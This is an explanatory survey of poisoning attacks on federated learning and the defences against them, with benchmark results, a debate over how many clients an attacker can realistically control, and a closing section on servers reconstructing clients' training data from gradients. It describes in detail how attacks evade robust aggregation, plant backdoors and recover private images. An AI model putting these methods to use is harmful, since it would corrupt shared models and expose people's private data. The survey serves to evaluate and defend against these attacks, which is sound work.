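The Min-Max attack, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, uses distances between whole updates. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction. The malicious update must stay no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. In the five-client example, the honest updates are at most 0.2 apart, so an attacker who wants to push the parameter down can send 0.9 instead of 100.

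| Rule | Attacker sends 100 | Attacker sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 (a tie) |

The trimmed mean is now further from the honest average than the plain mean, because it discards one of the two low values but also the honest 1.1 that would have balanced the other. Four clients tie under Krum, which breaks the tie by client number, so it returns 0.9 if client A comes first.

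An error of 3% hardly matters when every honest update raises the parameter. But late in training, the honest updates might be −0.1, 0.0, 0.0 and 0.1. An attacker who sends −0.1 moves the trimmed mean from 0 to −0.033. If the attacker repeats this every round, the parameter drifts down until the honest updates become positive enough to stop it. A real attacker does this to a very large number of parameters at once.

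Inner-product manipulation, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, exploits the same weakness. The attackers add up the honest updates and send the sum multiplied by a small negative number. Most robust rules limit only the distance between their output and the honest average. When the honest average is small, an output within that distance can point the opposite way, which makes the model worse. Krum's theorem rules this out, but only while its noise condition holds.

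The attack by Fang and colleagues assumes that the attackers know the server's rule. Against Krum, they estimate which way each parameter is moving and build a model shifted the other way by an amount λ. They run Krum on this model and the honest models from their own clients, and search for a λ at which Krum picks the shifted model. If they can't find one, they add more copies of the shifted model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the attack took about 97 times as long as normal training on handwritten digits.

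### Why heterogeneity helps the attacker

The attacker's 0.9 in the last example is identical to client A's honest update, so the server can't tell them apart from the numbers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi turned this into an attack called mimic in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). All the attackers copy one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much weight relative to other clients' data. Under this attack, robust rules lost accuracy only when clients' data differed.

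A small example shows why no aggregation rule can fully solve this problem. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. If the ten are attackers, the right answer is 0. If they are honest people with unusual data, it is 0.1. The server receives the same numbers either way, so any rule is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. More generally, let δ be the share of clients who might be attackers and ζ² the variance among honest updates. The same argument gives

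squared error ≥ δζ²/4.

Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for training has the same form, but it applies to the squared gradient of the final model instead of the squared error. No training method can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times δζ², however many rounds it runs. If clients have identical data, ζ is zero and this limit disappears.

The paper's partial remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. These averages are more alike than single updates, but one attacker can contaminate a whole group. With groups of two, 10 attackers among 50 clients can contaminate 10 of the 25 groups, which raises their share from 20% of clients to 40% of groups. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that random grouping gives no worst-case guarantee against heterogeneity.

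Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how much more damage attacks do when clients' data is uneven. They trained a digit classifier, with clients sending an update after every training step, and averaged the results over all the defences they tested. When the data was evenly divided among clients, accuracy was 87.2% under Min-Max and 88.7% under A Little Is Enough. When it was uneven, accuracy fell to 27.6% and 31.6%. Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. The mimic attack was mild, leaving accuracy at 91.2% on the uneven data.

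### The FLPoison benchmark

These figures come from FLPoison, a benchmark that tests 15 attacks against 17 defences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran every pair on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with the data split evenly or unevenly across clients. Clients either sent an update after every training step or made several passes over their data first. This gave 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, so the benchmark is more like training across a group of hospitals than training a phone keyboard.

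The table shows averages over these conditions. The accuracy columns cover the eight model-poisoning attacks, and the last two columns cover seven attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, most of them backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
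| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

On digits, Krum and the trimmed mean preserved less accuracy than the plain average. Bucketing, which applied Krum to group averages, came last in both accuracy columns. Krum was nevertheless among the best rules against backdoors on CIFAR-10, where FLTrust let almost half of them through. An operator who chose a defence using only one column could miss a serious weakness shown in another.

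FLTrust held up best against untargeted attacks. The server keeps a small clean dataset, trains on it every round and compares the direction of each client's update with its own. An update that points the opposite way gets no weight. The server scales the others to the length of its own update and weights them in proportion to how well their directions agree with it. This requires clean data that resembles the clients' data, which a server may not have. In FLPoison, the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

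DnC takes a random sample of parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates lie furthest out in that direction. FLAME groups updates by angle, clips those in the main group to the median length and adds noise. In tests on digits, average accuracy fell by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC, 20% with FLAME and 35% with Krum when the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%.

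Uneven data hurt most of the defences. On digits, with an update after every training step, accuracy with the median fell from 91.9% to 52.3% when the data became uneven, while accuracy with FLTrust fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%.

Crude attacks often did well. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy the most, followed closely by the Fang attack and then by sign flipping, in which the attacker reverses its honest update. Several defences only filter out certain patterns, so large, simple disturbances can get past them. None of the subtler attacks was designed specifically to defeat FLTrust or DnC, so the strong results of these two defences are little evidence that they would withstand an attacker who has studied them.

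### Two attacks from 2026

Most of the attacks above work best when the attackers can share information with each other. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that does not need this, so it suits malware that infects many phones and runs on each one without contacting the others. The attacker does not need to know the server's averaging rule or see anyone else's updates.

Each infected client first trains honestly. It then measures how much the global model has changed from round to round, on the theory that late in training these changes are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. Finally, it shifts its honest update in a harmful direction by the length of the resulting vector.

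When 20% of clients were attackers, the stronger of the attack's two versions cut accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 percentage points under SignGuard, a filter based on the signs of the updates, and by 79 points under FLAME. Accuracy fell much less under the older rules, by 12 points with the median, 12.5 with Multi-Krum and 15 with the trimmed mean. It fell by 7 points under FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues object to FLTrust because they think the server shouldn't hold client data, though an operator could perhaps collect a clean dataset another way.

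They also say that XFED beats earlier attacks in almost all cases, but their table shows a fair number of exceptions. Against the median on CIFAR-10, for instance, PoisonedFL, which relies on fake clients, cost 38 points and XFED 26. In most of the experiments, clients had similar data. (An attacker share of 20% is also very high for a phone network.)

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to strengthen existing attacks by confining them to a tiny part of the model, the "pill". The attacker picks a random neuron in the first layer, then the neuron in the next layer with the strongest connections to it, and so on. The last two layers contribute one neuron per class. An existing attack, such as Min-Max, then changes only the parameters in this chain. The attacker inserts the result into an otherwise normal update, gradually cuts the chain's connections to the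 rest of the model, and adjusts the sizes until the whole update has an ordinary length and direction. Defences that use distance or angle over all parameters then mostly measure the normal part.

The experiments used small pictures of clothing and 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. Without an attack, the model's error rate was about 11% under both Multi-Krum and FLTrust. Under Multi-Krum, ordinary sign flipping left the error rate at about 11%, but sign flipping with a pill raised it to 76%. Under FLTrust, an attack designed for the trimmed mean had no visible effect alone but raised the error rate to 58% with a pill.

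The attack has limits. With 10% malicious clients and evenly divided data, the error rate under FLTrust never exceeded 14%. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, DnC's error rate rose from 44% to at most 54% on evenly divided data, while FLTrust's rose from 48% to as much as 89%. Guo and colleagues also built a defence designed with knowledge of the pill, which checked both distance and angle, but report that it didn't stop the attack.

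### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. FLPoison includes one, CRFL, which defends against backdoors. In each round, the server clips the global model's parameters and adds random noise. To classify an input, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the finished model and combines their predictions by vote, a technique called randomised smoothing.

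The noise makes the proof possible. Suppose an attacker has moved the model from W to W′. If the distance between them is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of W and of W′ are nearly indistinguishable, so the votes can't differ much. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every parameter, a class with 90% of the votes keeps its majority as long as

‖W − W′‖ ≤ 1.28σ.

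CRFL's certificate is more complicated because it also has to bound how far an attack during training can move the final model. As before, adding more noise lets the certificate cover larger attacks, but the noisy copies make more mistakes.

In FLPoison's CIFAR-10 experiments with backdoors and similar attacks, CRFL's ordinary accuracy averaged 53.9%, compared with 64.2% for plain averaging and 73.7% for the median. The noise and clipping presumably explain much of this gap. Triggering inputs also worked more often under CRFL (63.4%) than under plain averaging (57.9%). This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to attacks within the certified size. A certificate is useful to an operator only if that size covers the attacks the operator expects and the remaining accuracy is good enough.

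### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A test that uses only attacks older than the defence shows very little, because the designer probably had those attacks in mind. FLTrust had the best results against untargeted attacks in 2025, and a year later the pill attack evaded it. Testers should therefore let the attacker design an attack using full knowledge of the server's rule and settings, as Fang and colleagues did with Krum. If the real attacker wouldn't know the rule, testers can run a second test in which the attacker lacks that knowledge.

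Testers also need to tune the attack, since a published formula may give a weak version. A Little Is Enough had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute to values of z that were too small. Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5 in their digit experiment with 12 attackers among 51 clients, although their formula gives about 0.6 for those numbers. FLPoison prints a different formula, which gives about 0.36 for the same numbers. A tester who relied on either formula would run a much weaker attack than the one that broke Krum in 2019.

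Tests should still include older attacks. On the clothing pictures, ordinary sign flipping produced a 94% error rate under plain averaging, compared with 67% for the version with a pill. Testers should report each defence's worst result across all attacks, alongside the result for plain averaging under the same attacks. This comparison shows when a defence makes things worse, as Krum can.

Testers should also vary the share of attackers and how uneven the data is, because either can change whether a rule appears robust. For rules such as Krum, they should include a run with more attackers than the number the server assumes (f), since a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

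## How many participants an attacker can control: Google's production study and its critics

Many tests of robust rules give the attacker about 20% of the clients. For a keyboard app on a billion phones, the attacker would have to control 200 million of them. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) examined what attacks can do at shares an attacker might plausibly control. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, and the other two had devised the Min-Max attack. They concluded that federated learning on phones is "highly robust" to untargeted attacks, even with defences that need little computation.

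Critics of Google's study replied that an attacker doesn't need to take over real phones, because software can imitate them cheaply. Both sides ran careful experiments, but they tested very different shares of attacker-controlled participants.

### What a botnet would cost

A botnet is a set of devices that an attacker controls remotely. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to get a botnet that can send crafted updates. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and unlock their software, pay for access to a botnet that nobody has detected, or build a new one by compromising a popular app. The botnet then has to evade anti-malware services and Android's checks for tampered devices. The attacker may also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change.

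At $25 a phone, the hardware alone would cost this much for a keyboard with a billion users:

| Attacker share | Phones | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 1% | 10 million | $250 million |
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |

A team with this kind of access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control more than 10% of participants, but could probably also take over the server, which is a different kind of attack.

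From this, the researchers derive two realistic attackers. The first can only corrupt the data on its clients, does so once before training starts, and never sees the global model. This attacker might reach 0.1% of clients. The second breaks into devices, reads the global model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and sends crafted updates throughout training. This requires much more access, so the researchers propose a ceiling of 0.01% of clients.

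These ceilings come from surveys and discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop, rather than from counts of compromised devices. They also depend on the size of the federation, because an attacker pays for each phone. In a federation of 10,000 phones, 1% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. The ceilings are therefore plausible for Gboard but provide little information about a small app.

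### Accuracy losses under plain averaging

The researchers simulated federated training on three datasets. FEMNIST contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, and the researchers split each person's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase among 5,000. The task in Purchase is to sort shoppers into 100 groups by which of 600 products they bought. The server drew 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two.

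The data-poisoning attacker swapped labels and gave each of its clients a very large amount of bad data. The model-poisoning attacker trained the model to make more mistakes and multiplied the resulting update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
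| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A drop in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% is hard to call "highly robust". The model makes 60% more mistakes, even though the attacker controls only about three of the 34,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service, and that a competitor might attack to cause such a drop. Their phrase "highly robust" makes more sense as a reply to earlier papers, which claimed that a single compromised client stops plain averaging from producing a working model.

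The accuracy measure also makes the results look better. For runs with and without the attack, the study recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. But under plain averaging, one enormous update ruins the model, and the study notes that it learns nothing further. The 73.4% is therefore probably the accuracy the model had reached before the server first drew an attacker. With three compromised clients, about 89% of 500-round runs would include at least one attack, and half of all runs would have their first within about 160 rounds. An operator who tests the model every round and keeps the best version could still release a usable model, but one who releases the last version often could not.

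The figures also have problems. The loss on FEMNIST is 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning in the introduction, but about 2 for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning in the results section. Also, 0.01% of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients is a tenth of a client, and the researchers don't explain how they simulated that. The losses under plain averaging are therefore only a rough guide.

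### How often the server draws an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to sampling. If attackers are rare and the server draws few clients, many rounds contain no attacker. With N clients, c of them compromised and n drawn at random, the chance that a round contains at least one attacker is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^c.

If 100 of a million clients are compromised (0.01%) and each round draws 1,000 clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

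| Clients drawn per round | Rounds with an attacker | Weight of one attacker in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39.4% | 0.02% |

Drawing more clients per round makes an attack in each round more likely but reduces each attacker's weight. These two effects roughly cancel out if the server limits the size of updates. Otherwise, an attacker can make up for the lower weight by sending a larger update.

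Real training runs also last for many rounds. The Japanese Gboard model trained for 3,000 rounds, each using 6,500 phones from a population of 35.5 million. If an attacker had controlled 0.01% of the population and the server had sampled phones uniformly at random, about 48% of the rounds would have included at least one compromised phone.

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) makes a related objection. Security depends on the worst case, and a compromised client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training, when few honest rounds are left to repair the model. The paper concedes that this is unlikely when few clients are compromised. But in the phone-scale example with a million clients, the chance that the server selects at least one attacker in the last ten rounds is 63%, so sampling alone doesn't make plain averaging safe.

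### Norm clipping at low attacker shares

The case for robustness is much stronger when the server uses a simple defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and let the attacker adapt to each. Against clipping, for example, the attacker knew the cap and scaled its update to match it. At the proposed ceilings, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three tasks. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

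A short calculation shows why clipping works so well against a small attacker. Suppose the server caps every update at norm M, weights clients equally and adds their average to the global model. If the attacker share is α, the attacker's updates can move the model by at most αM per round on average, and over T rounds by at most

αTM.

Over 3,000 rounds, the bound on how far an attacker can move the model is 0.3 times the cap with 0.01% of clients, 30 times with 1%, and 150 times with 5%. Honest clients' updates also counteract the attacker's during training, so the model would normally move less than this. The bound applies to distance and not accuracy, and the backdoor experiments showed that a small change in the right place can be enough to create a backdoor.

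Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a 5,000-round test in which 0.1% of clients sent crafted updates. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm clipping. That is still a good result for a rule that takes hardly more computation than an average. Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when a round has thousands of clients.

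Limiting how many examples each client can contribute is even simpler, and may be enough against data poisoning. The average honest client had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. Even when attackers who controlled 1% of the clients used a thousand times as many, the loss of accuracy on these two tasks was negligible under plain averaging. The software on the phone could enforce the limit, but an attacker who controls that software could ignore it.

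All these results are about untargeted attacks. The study does not show whether a backdoor on rare inputs would get past clipping if attackers controlled the same shares of participants.

### MPAF and the fake client

Cao and Gong accept that taking over a large share of real phones is unrealistic. Their attacker instead runs fake clients in Android emulators. One computer can run several emulators, and the attacker has full control over each, with no need to evade anti-malware software on somebody else's device.

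However, a fake client has no genuine data, and most earlier attacks needed some in order to estimate what honest updates look like. MPAF uses only the global model that the server sends to each selected client. Before the attack, the attacker creates a model W′ with random parameters, which is no better than guessing. In every round, each fake client sends

λ(W′ − G),

where G is the current global model and λ is a large number, a million in most of the experiments. If a parameter stands at 2.00 in the global model and at 0.50 in the random one, the fake client sends −1.5 million. The averaging or a defence may shrink this, but it still pulls the parameter towards 0.50.

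Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine clients on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and Purchase. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model's accuracy to that of random guessing on all three. With 100 fake clients, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32 percentage points under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew the number of fake clients and trimmed accordingly. Sending random noise, or the reverse of the last global change, lowered accuracy by at most four points. When the server combined norm clipping with the trimmed mean, accuracy on the clothing pictures still fell from 85% to at best 68%.

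Varying the share of clients that the server drew in each round between 1% and 100% made little difference. This counters the argument from sampling, but only for a large attacker. When 10% of the population is fake, a round of any reasonable size will contain fake clients.

### PoisonedFL and pushing in one direction

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF's updates often counteract each other. More than 35% of the numbers in its updates changed sign from one round to the next, probably because the attack pushes a parameter back once it has moved past its value in the random model. The Fang attack had the same problem late in training. If a defence also weakens each update, the attack may have little overall effect.

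The PoisonedFL attack randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter before it starts and keeps it throughout. Pushes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 10 over 1,000 rounds. If the direction were random each round, they would typically add up to only about 0.3. The initial choice can be random because a model stops working once it has moved far enough in a random direction.

The attacker still has to get its updates past a defence it knows nothing about, so it adjusts their size as follows:

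1. It takes the change in the global model over the last round and subtracts its own last update, rescaled to the same length. What remains is a rough estimate of the honest clients' contribution. The attacker copies the relative sizes of these numbers but uses its own fixed directions.
2. It makes the whole update proportional to the length of the last global change, at first eight times as long.
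3. It looks at the last 50 rounds and counts how many parameters moved in the direction it had chosen. If the count is no better than chance, the server is probably filtering out the updates, so the attacker multiplies the scaling factor by 0.7. It doesn't let the factor fall below 0.5.

In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 would move in the direction the attacker wants by chance. A count above roughly 501,200 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the attacker treats it as a sign that the attack is working. The attacker can get this feedback from the global model even if the server never reveals which updates it rejected.

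The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. Xie and colleagues call this 20% because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but fake clients made up 16.7% of the total. The server drew 10% of all clients in each round, so an average round included 24 fake clients. The table shows error rates for two of the five datasets. Random guessing gives an error rate of 99% on Purchase and 90% on CIFAR-10.

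| Rule | Purchase: no attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10: no attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 34.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.1% | 12.1% | 73.6% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| Median | 16.7% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.4% | 35.1% | 53.9% | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
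| FLTrust | 21.5% | 23.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 12.3% | 12.0% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 37.0% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | 18.3% | 34.9% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 61.6% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 16.7% | 16.7% | 99.4% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% |

FLCert trains several global models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, but PoisonedFL's updates are unusually consistent. None of the eight defences withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, and only FLAME came close to doing so on Purchase. The CIFAR-10 classifier was already poor without an attack, but the attack also raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 2–5% to at least 75% under every defence.

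PoisonedFL's effect depends on the number of fake clients. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients for 1,200 genuine ones were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The lowest ratio tested was 1%, a hundred times the production study's ceiling of 0.01% for crafted updates, so the results don't refute the finding that clipping works at 0.01%. It would be useful to test that share with fixed directions over several thousand rounds, because the production study's long run used attacks that were not designed to build up from round to round.

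Xie and colleagues also tried defences designed to stop PoisonedFL. One measured how often the values in each client's updates changed sign between rounds. It caught the fake clients until they flipped about 8% of their signs at random. Another looked for clients that sent nearly identical updates, and failed once the attacker added enough noise to each copy. With either change, the attack still ruined the model. These defences would also be hard to use on phones, because they need a history for each client and the server may never select the same phone twice. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates they need to inspect.

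### Whether fake clients can get in

The two sides mainly disagree about whether an attacker can get fake clients into a production system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep them out. In their view, a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation, the check that a device is genuine and runs unmodified software, before it deploys federated learning. Xie and colleagues give Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could flood with phones emulated on a laptop. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, say that large numbers of fake clients can't enter Gboard or Siri, but might enter applications built on third-party software.

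None of the experiments in the production study, MPAF or PoisonedFL settles how many participants an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test the admission checks, and neither group of critics reports getting an emulated phone into a real federation. The critics show that an emulator can imitate a phone, but not that it can pass attestation. An operator could fairly easily authorise a direct test, in which testers would try to enrol emulated phones and record how many the server accepted, how often it selected them, and how long they stayed before removal.

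Even without admission checks, larger federations are harder to attack with fake clients. To match PoisonedFL's 5% ratio in a federation of 1,200 clients, an attacker needs 60 fake clients, which a few computers may be able to run. In a federation of a billion phones, the attacker would need 50 million. Emulators are cheap, but Cao and Gong give no price for running that many, and an operator might well notice the traffic. The threat is therefore most credible for small and medium-sized federations with open enrolment. Federations of organisations bound by contract are harder to enter, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

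An attacker can also combine compromised and fake clients. Mozaffari and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises a few real clients and trains an image generator on their data. The generator then produces plausible data for many fake clients, which lets the attacker use attacks that need honest-looking updates. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest this might suit networks of security cameras or wi-fi routers, where an attacker can buy access to devices already in a botnet. Counting only the compromised devices would then badly understate the share of clients the attacker controls.

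Phones no longer compute updates in Google's new Gboard design, so a fake phone can't send the crafted updates that MPAF and PoisonedFL rely on. A fake phone could still send bad data if it got past the admission checks. The relevant parts of the production study would then be the 0.1% ceiling and the limit on data per client.

### TFLlib and backdoors at 1% to 10%

Chen and colleagues built a framework called TFLlib to test attacks when the attacker's clients can act only in rounds where the server draws them. They simulated 100 clients, of which the attacker controlled 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10%, and the server drew ten at random each round. The server used plain averaging with no defence. Clients had uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections. The attackers weren't supposed to scale up their updates.

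For backdoors, they report the mean attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, along with how much it varied:

mean = (1/k) Σ a_t

spread = √[(1/k) Σ (a_t − mean)²]

Here a_t is the success rate in round t and k is the number of rounds in the last tenth, which is 200 for the image tasks and 50 for the others. Chen and colleagues call the second measure a variance, but it is a standard deviation. A backdoor that works on half of its inputs in every round and one that alternates between total success and total failure both have a mean of 50%, but the first has a spread of zero and the second has a spread of 50 percentage points. If only the final round counted, the alternating backdoor would score either 100% or 0%.

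Under idealised conditions, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. With uneven data and unreliable clients, the results depended much more on the task:

| Data | Results under the more realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | The rare-input backdoor worked consistently; model replacement, Neurotoxin and a trigger split among clients did much worse |
| Purchase | The split trigger worked well at one attacker share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; model replacement mostly failed |
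| CIFAR-10 | Several attacks still had high success rates, but some varied widely between rounds |
| Film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still had high success rates, and the stronger ones did little damage to ordinary accuracy |

Model replacement may have done badly partly because it depends on scaling, which the test's rules excluded. A larger attacker share didn't always produce a stronger backdoor, so testing at a single share could miss the worst case.

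Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstate the risk of poisoning. Their backdoor results support the narrower claim that an attack's success under ideal conditions doesn't reliably predict its success on a particular task. They also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete, so TFLlib can't yet confirm or refute the production study. They present attacker control of 1% to 10% of participants as realistic, but even 1% is ten times the production study's ceiling for data poisoning.

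Two of their probability examples overstate how hard it is to attack under random selection. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten. That figure assumes the server can draw the same client twice in a round. Without repeats, the attacker needs 69. The correction is small and does not change the point that nobody should assume four attackers in every round.

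In their other, more important example, Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, because each client has a 10% chance of selection per round and 0.1⁵ is 0.00001. This is the chance that one particular client takes part in five given rounds in a row. But an attacker with ten of the 100 clients only needs the server to select any one of them each round. The chance of that is about 67% per round, and about 13% for five rounds in a row.

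Of the fourteen platforms and simulators they surveyed, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list a robust rule, and in each case it is Krum, Bulyan or both. None lists norm clipping as a defence against poisoning, although Shejwalkar and colleagues found in the production study that it protected the model about as well as the more computationally demanding rules they tested. In their tests without an attack, Krum cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%, while clipping left it unchanged. Twelve of the fourteen list differential privacy, which usually involves clipping, so operators may be able to get some of this protection by turning it on. They would need to check that the software clips each client's whole update, because clipping each training example's contribution on the client does not stop an attacker who writes the update directly.

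## A server that reconstructs its clients' data

The attacks described so far are by clients against the model. The server's operator can also attack the clients by reconstructing their data from the updates they send. This is called gradient inversion, and it is possible because an update depends on the data that produced it. A curious server runs the training as agreed and only analyses the updates it receives. A dishonest server also alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more.

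A client is easiest to attack when it takes a single training step and sends its gradient, which lists how the model's error would change with each parameter. In federated averaging, a client usually takes many steps and sends only the total change to the parameters.

### Exact recovery from a single layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input x. A neuron multiplies x by its weights w and adds a number b, called the bias, to get z = w·x + b. If L is the model's error on one example, then

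∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z.

The gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input.

Suppose the input is three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and ∂L/∂z is −0.4. The client sends gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. The server recovers the pixels by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient, which requires only one neuron with a non-zero bias gradient.

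If the client trains on several examples at once, the division gives a weighted mixture of them. However, many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values of z with zero. An example that gives a neuron a negative z adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the server can still recover that example exactly. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, measured how often this happens by chance. With 1,000 neurons, random weights and batches of 100, a curious server recovered about 20% of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and 4% to 6% of handwritten digits. For film reviews, the share fell from 90% in batches of 20 to 13% in batches of 200.

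A recent attack recovers far more examples by subtracting the contributions of those it has already recovered. Suppose one neuron responds only to example A, another to A and B, and a third to B and C. The server recovers A from the first neuron, subtracts A's contribution from the second to get B, and subtracts B's contribution from the third to get C. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses this method to recover 94% to 100% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from an honestly trained model. The attack needs an update from a single training step and a model that begins with a fully connected ReLU layer, which is rare in image classifiers.

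### Searching for data that fits the gradient

For other models, the server can search. It starts with random data x′ and a random label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to reduce the distance to the gradient g that the client sent:

minimise ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖².

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered small pictures almost perfectly this way, along with three sentences from a conference website. They used models with random weights and replaced ReLU with a smoother function to make the search work. Noise strong enough to stop the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 76% to about 45%.

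In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) reconstructed images by matching only the gradient's direction, because its length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They also favoured smooth images. This produced recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers, though the reconstructions of some pictures revealed almost nothing. Most reconstructions from a batch of 100 small pictures were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object.

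These results suggested that federated learning leaks a lot of client data. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) objected in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that real clients train for many steps on many examples. They measured the visual difference between original and reconstructed pictures on a scale where zero means identical, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The table shows results for one of the two attacks they tested.

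| Local training steps | CIFAR-10, 4 pictures | CIFAR-100, 8 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Geiping and colleagues found that even 100 local training steps did not prevent a picture from being reconstructed. But in that test, the client trained repeatedly on one picture with a very low learning rate, so the model hardly changed and each step produced nearly the same gradient. With more data and larger steps, the gradient changes between steps, and the server sees only the client's starting and final models. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that estimates the gradients at several points in between.

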